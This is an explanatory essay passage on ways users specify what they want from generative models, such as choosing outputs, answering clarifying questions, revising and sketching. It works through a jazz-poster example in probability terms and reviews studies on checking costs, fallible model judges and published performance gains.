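Suppose someone needs a summary of a report that would take 50 minutes to read and another 15 to summarise. A model can write the summary in a minute, but checking it for omissions still requires reading the report. With 50 minutes of reading, five minutes of comparison and a 30% chance of a ten-minute repair, the whole process takes 59 minutes on average. Using the model therefore saves six minutes out of 65, and saving the full hour would require skipping the check.

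Checking a sample takes less time than checking every claim, but it misses many errors. If two of a report's 40 claims are false and the reader checks ten at random, the reader has a 56% chance of missing both. It is usually better to start with the claims that would do the most damage if they were wrong.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that AI tools can make work take longer overall. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI allowed on a random selection of the tasks. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's work, so checking explains only part of the slowdown. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure may no longer hold, but people may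 still be poor judges of how much time a tool saves them.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

Having another model check the output saves the user time, but it may misread the request in the same way as the generator. If the client's "lively" meant bright colours and the generator filled the rooftop with people, a checker that also associates "lively" with crowds will pass the poster. Suppose the generator and the checker each misread one request in five. Both would misread the same request only 4% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but if they always made the same mistakes, a wrong output would get through 20% of the time.

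Sometimes a checker bases its criteria on the output it is checking. Szymanski and colleagues had people and five language models write criteria before and after seeing the answers. People added criteria for things that were missing or wrong, but the models mostly turned what was already there into requirements. When one answer gave a student more than a hint, a teacher wrote that it should have stopped after the first step, while a model added a criterion requiring a step-by-step breakdown of what came next. The models were from 2024 and had simple instructions, and better prompting might have made them more critical.

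A checker can also fail to apply the standard it has been given. In a test on 1,000 health conversations, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of each grading criterion and changed nothing else. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 16.8% did for pairs with answers from Google's Gemma, and 32.2% for pairs with answers from Meta's Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been exact opposites, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a failure.

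Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, warns that layers of model judges can agree with one another while drifting from human judgment, for example by rewarding fluency over accuracy. It recommends comparing the judges' verdicts with people's or with the requirements of the task.

Checking outputs with code is more predictable than checking them with a model, but the code can be based on the same misreading of what the user wants. In the EvalGen study, two participants wanted to keep hashtags out of the results, and both got a Python check that looked for the # symbol. One participant was happy for "#Nike" to become "Nike", so the check worked. The other didn't want Nike in the list at all, and the check passed lists that still included it. Grading more outputs didn't help this participant, because every check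 the tool had written had the same flaw.

Tests have this weakness too if a model writes them from the original request. A model that leaves out the rounding a grocery bill needs may write a program that returns 15.4401 and a test that checks for the same number, so the program will pass. Comparing the output with a real receipt for 15.44 would reveal the error.

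## The four methods applied to one commission

The jazz client wants a poster with twelve details, each with four equally likely options, so specifying the whole target takes 24 bits. To compare the four methods, suppose the details are independent, and the model has a 90% chance of following a detail stated in words, copies a sketched layout exactly and picks at random where it has no instruction. The client knows the right option for every detail but begins by asking for "a good poster for a jazz festival", which specifies none of them.

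### One step with each method

In selection, the client sees four posters and picks the one with the most details right. In a clarifying question, the assistant asks about one detail and lists the four options for it. In a revision, the client sees a first poster with about nine details wrong, notices four of them and gives the right options in one message. In structured control, the client sketches a layout that sets the pose, the subject's place in the frame, the viewpoint, the position of the title and the border.

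| Step | Most it can convey | Details right, on average | Chance that all twelve are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 3.0 | 1 in 16.8 million |
| Choose the best of four | 2 bits | 4.6 | 1 in 4.2 million |
| Answer one question | 2 bits | 3.7 | 1 in 4.7 million |
| State four details | 8 bits | 5.6 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Sketch the layout | 10 bits | 6.8 | 1 in 16,000 |

Choosing among four posters gets more details right than answering a question, because the client can pick one that happened to get several right at once. But those details aren't added to the prompt, as an answer would be, so a new poster from the same prompt would go back to three correct details on average. A question can also be about the detail the client cares about most, while the four posters vary at random in every detail.

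The figure for revision assumes the model makes a new poster. An editor that changed only the four faults would raise the average to 6.6.

The sketch achieves the most in one step, but it may take several minutes to draw, while answering a question takes one click. Larger galleries also take more time. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that people spent longer on each round when they had more options to judge.

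### Combining the steps

Together, the methods can supply all 24 bits. The sketch fixes five details. The client states four more: the main subject, the setting, the time of day and the drawing style. Three questions settle the palette, the lettering and the mood. The model can still get any of the seven details in words wrong, so the chance that one poster is right is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

If the system makes four posters, the chance that at least one is right is

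1 − (1 − 0.48)⁴ ≈ 0.93.

By this point the client's choice gives the model no new information about the target. It only lets the client reject posters with mistakes, which is far easier than searching through millions of combinations. If the system had skipped the three questions, each poster would have had about a 1% chance of being right, and a set of four about a 4% chance of including a right one. Selection therefore works best as the final step, when each poster already has a fair chance of being right.

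Making four posters instead of one raises the chance of getting at least one right the most, by about 47 percentage points, when a single poster has a 37% chance of being right. If the model followed each stated detail 99% of the time, a single poster would be right 93% of the time and the other three would seldom be needed.

The order depends on the client knowing what they want. If they can't choose a palette, lettering or mood until they see examples, they can't usefully answer the three questions, and the chance of success with four posters falls back to 4%. An early gallery could help them decide and bring the chance back to 93%. A client with a vague goal should therefore choose twice, first to work out what they want and later to discard mistakes.

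The 93% figure is also correct only if the four posters go wrong independently. If the model misreads "lively" in the same way every time, making four posters instead of one leaves the chance at 48%.

### Choosing and revising under one budget

No published study seems to have given the same people all four methods with the same model and time limit, but several have tested two or more. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing with revising, using software in place of the user and prompts that combined five to seven concepts, such as objects, colours and spatial relations.

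To choose, a vision model picked the best of several pictures. To revise, a vision model compared one picture with the prompt and wrote an instruction for an image editor. It could also return to the previous picture or start again. In one case it told the editor to make a "lively" flamingo look more animated, and the editor made the picture look like a cartoon. The vision model then returned to the previous picture and told the editor to show spread wings and dancing instead.

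The table shows the percentage of prompts that Qwen-Image, an openly available generator, satisfied completely. Each new or edited picture counts as one call.

| Calls | Choosing only | Revising only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.6 | 37.2 | |
| 4 | 41.1 | 48.4 | 41.3 |
| 8 | 44.8 | 60.0 | 57.6 |
| 16 | 52.1 | 69.2 | 69.6 |

A single picture succeeded 32.3% of the time. If each picture's chance were independent, at least one of four would succeed 79% of the time, but when the vision model chose from four, the success rate was only 41.1%. The vision model may have overlooked some good pictures, but the generator also seems to have failed repeatedly on the same prompts. The 93% for the jazz poster is therefore probably too high, especially if the brief contains something the generator often gets wrong.

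Revising did much better than choosing. With Qwen-Image, mixing the two barely improved on revising alone. The mixture helped more with GPT-Image-1, where it satisfied 76.8% of prompts with six concepts, compared with 69.6% for revising alone.

The vision model had the complete goal in writing, so this experiment tested how well each method corrects the generator's mistakes, not how well it finds out what a person wants. When Vafa and colleagues gave people an equal number of attempts with each method, choosing pictures beat rewriting prompts. They had to generate a new picture from each new prompt, whereas the vision model could edit the one it had.

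For the jazz client, this suggests picking the best of the four posters and then editing it. If errors are independent, there is a more than 99.9% chance that at least one of the four has no more than one wrong detail, so a single edit would usually be enough. A mask would help protect the rest of the poster.

### Drawing first, then writing

Park, George and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*, asked 30 designers and design students to edit pictures to match targets. They used typed instructions with a brush for marking the area to change, pen marks drawn on the picture, or both. On average, participants rated typing 4.8 out of 7 for how well it supported step-by-step refinement, drawing 5.8 and both together 6.2.

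The best method depended on the edit. Showing which way an object should face took 16.9 seconds with a pen and 30.3 seconds by typing. For adding objects, changing shapes and changing patterns, the times did not differ significantly. When participants could use both methods, 27 of the 30 combined them to add an object, but they mostly used arrows to move one. They relied more on words to change a shape, because it is easier to type "double-decker bus" than to draw one.

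Most participants drew first and then added words, the same order as on the jazz poster. But Park and colleagues didn't measure whether the finished pictures matched the targets better. Participants also used a mouse when typing and a pen when drawing, so the device may explain some of the difference.

*SketchFlex* (2025) also combines sketches with text and lets users adjust single objects afterwards. Users rated it 6.25 for control on average, compared with 3.41 for text alone. When an object came out wrong, they all preferred to adjust that object rather than change their sketch. One complained that with the other methods, changing the prompt or a region altered the whole picture.

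### Adding questions to the mixture

*Twin Co-Adaptive Dialogue for Progressive Image Generation* (2025) combines clarifying questions with prompt revision. Twenty people each completed 30 sessions. They most often needed four rounds to get a satisfactory result, which was the case in 21.1% of sessions. This figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the questions contributed.

Asking questions may also work well alongside choosing images. The image-choosing system APPO struggles when the prompt omits the main subject, which is an obvious thing to ask about. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest combining their trained questioner with APPO, but they call the idea speculative and haven't tested it.

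Other systems combine asking and choosing in one step. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), a language model gives several answers and labels each with its interpretation of the request, so the user can pick the right one without first answering a question. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), the user chooses between two outputs, and the system then states what it infers from the choice. If the jazz client picked a rooftop scene in muted colours, such a system might infer that the client likes both the rooftop and the colours. The client could keep the first inference and remove the second, which would clear up much of the ambiguity that a choice alone leaves.

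The number of questions matters too. *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026) tested one language model under different rules for asking about unclear requests for three-dimensional designs. The most restrictive rule produced by far the worst shapes, but forcing extra rounds of questions added work without useful gains.

It makes sense to settle broad choices before fine ones. HRFD, the system by Wang and colleagues that learns from liked and disliked pictures, deals with overall style first, then composition and colour, then details such as texture. On the jazz poster, choosing a 1920s style would rule out many kinds of lettering, so the assistant would not have to ask about them.

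### When each method suits

The client may leave a detail out because they take it for granted, lack the words for it or haven't decided. The table shows which of these omissions each method can repair.

| Method | What it asks of the user | Omissions it repairs | What it can't repair | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Recognise the closest output | Undecided details, and those the user can't describe | A detail missing from every option | The goal is vague and outputs are easy to inspect |
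| Revision | Notice a fault and describe the change | Details taken for granted, once an output gets them wrong | Faults the user can't see or explain | The goal is fixed and mistakes are cheap |
| Clarifying question | Give or choose an answer | Details taken for granted, and undecided ones if the options help | A detail nobody thinks to ask about | Errors are costly or outputs are hard to inspect |
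| Structured control | Draw, point or set a value | Details the user can't describe | A detail with no suitable control | The goal is fixed and exact |

DimSteer's sliders are an exception, since they can also help a writer whose goal is vague.

Some omissions don't need to be fixed. *Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026) distinguishes delegation from indifference. A client who delegates the border trusts the designer's judgement but could still be unhappy with a bad border, whereas an indifferent client would accept any border, so asking them about it wastes their time.

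The same paper explains why words suit loose goals, while direct specification suits exact ones. Let σ be the number of bits the output has to get right. Describing the output in words takes at least σ + Δ bits, where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to describe a specialised subject in a general-purpose language. Specifying it directly takes H + R bits however few details the user cares about, where H is the information in the complete output and R is the redundancy of the formal language.

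For the poster, H is 24. Suppose Δ is 6 and R is 2. A client who cares about four details needs at least 14 bits in words, compared with 26 for a direct specification. If the client cares about all twelve, words take at least 30 bits, so direct specification is shorter. The two lengths are equal at ten details. This comparison counts only the length of the message, not the time needed to learn a drawing program. It also assumes a language with exact meanings, such as code, so it applies only loosely to a rough sketch.

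### Why published gains don't give a ranking

The methods' published gains are not a reliable way to rank them, because the numbers depend heavily on how researchers ran the comparison. These gains include 19.8% for visual questions and more than twofold for choosing pictures.

The measure alone can change the result. In a test of poster designs with simulated users, *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* reports that its system, APE, raised similarity to the target by 83.7% on DINOv2, a neural network that compares the content of pictures, but by 8.6% on DreamSim for the same posters. Compared with letting a language model choose the questions itself, APE scored higher on DINOv2 (0.586 to 0.548) but slightly lower on DreamSim (0.592 to 0.605).

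The measured gain also depends on how well participants do without the method. In APE's study of real users, the gain over writing prompts by hand was only about 10% among those who used image generators at least weekly, because they did better without APE. Among everyone else it was about 24%. Recruiting a different mix of people could therefore change the overall gain, although only 35 of the 128 participants were in the experienced group and the difference between the groups' gains was not statistically significant.

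Results also vary with the model. On prompts with seven concepts, Jaiswal and colleagues' mixture of revising and choosing beat choosing alone by 16.9 percentage points with Qwen-Image, 10.6 with GPT-Image-1 and 8.3 with Nano Banana. The tests of the last two models used a slightly smaller budget and fewer prompts.

How good a method looks can depend heavily on the size of the budget. In the same study's tests on Qwen-Image, revising beat choosing by 1.6 points with two calls and by 17.1 points with 16 calls.

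Equal time doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025), 21 designers spent 10.5 minutes on each of four ways of giving feedback on generated screens. They made 1,063 choices between pairs but edited only 64 screens directly. Other experts agreed with 49.2% of the choices, about the rate expected by chance, and preferred the edited screen to the original 76.1% of the time. But each choice was between two designs that had passed a quality filter, so the pairs were probably harder to judge than a design before and after editing. When the researchers used the feedback to train models, comments attached to marks on the screen worked best overall, although this method produced neither the most examples nor the highest agreement. The feedback was meant to improve screens in general, so the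 study doesn't show which method would get one designer closest to a particular screen.
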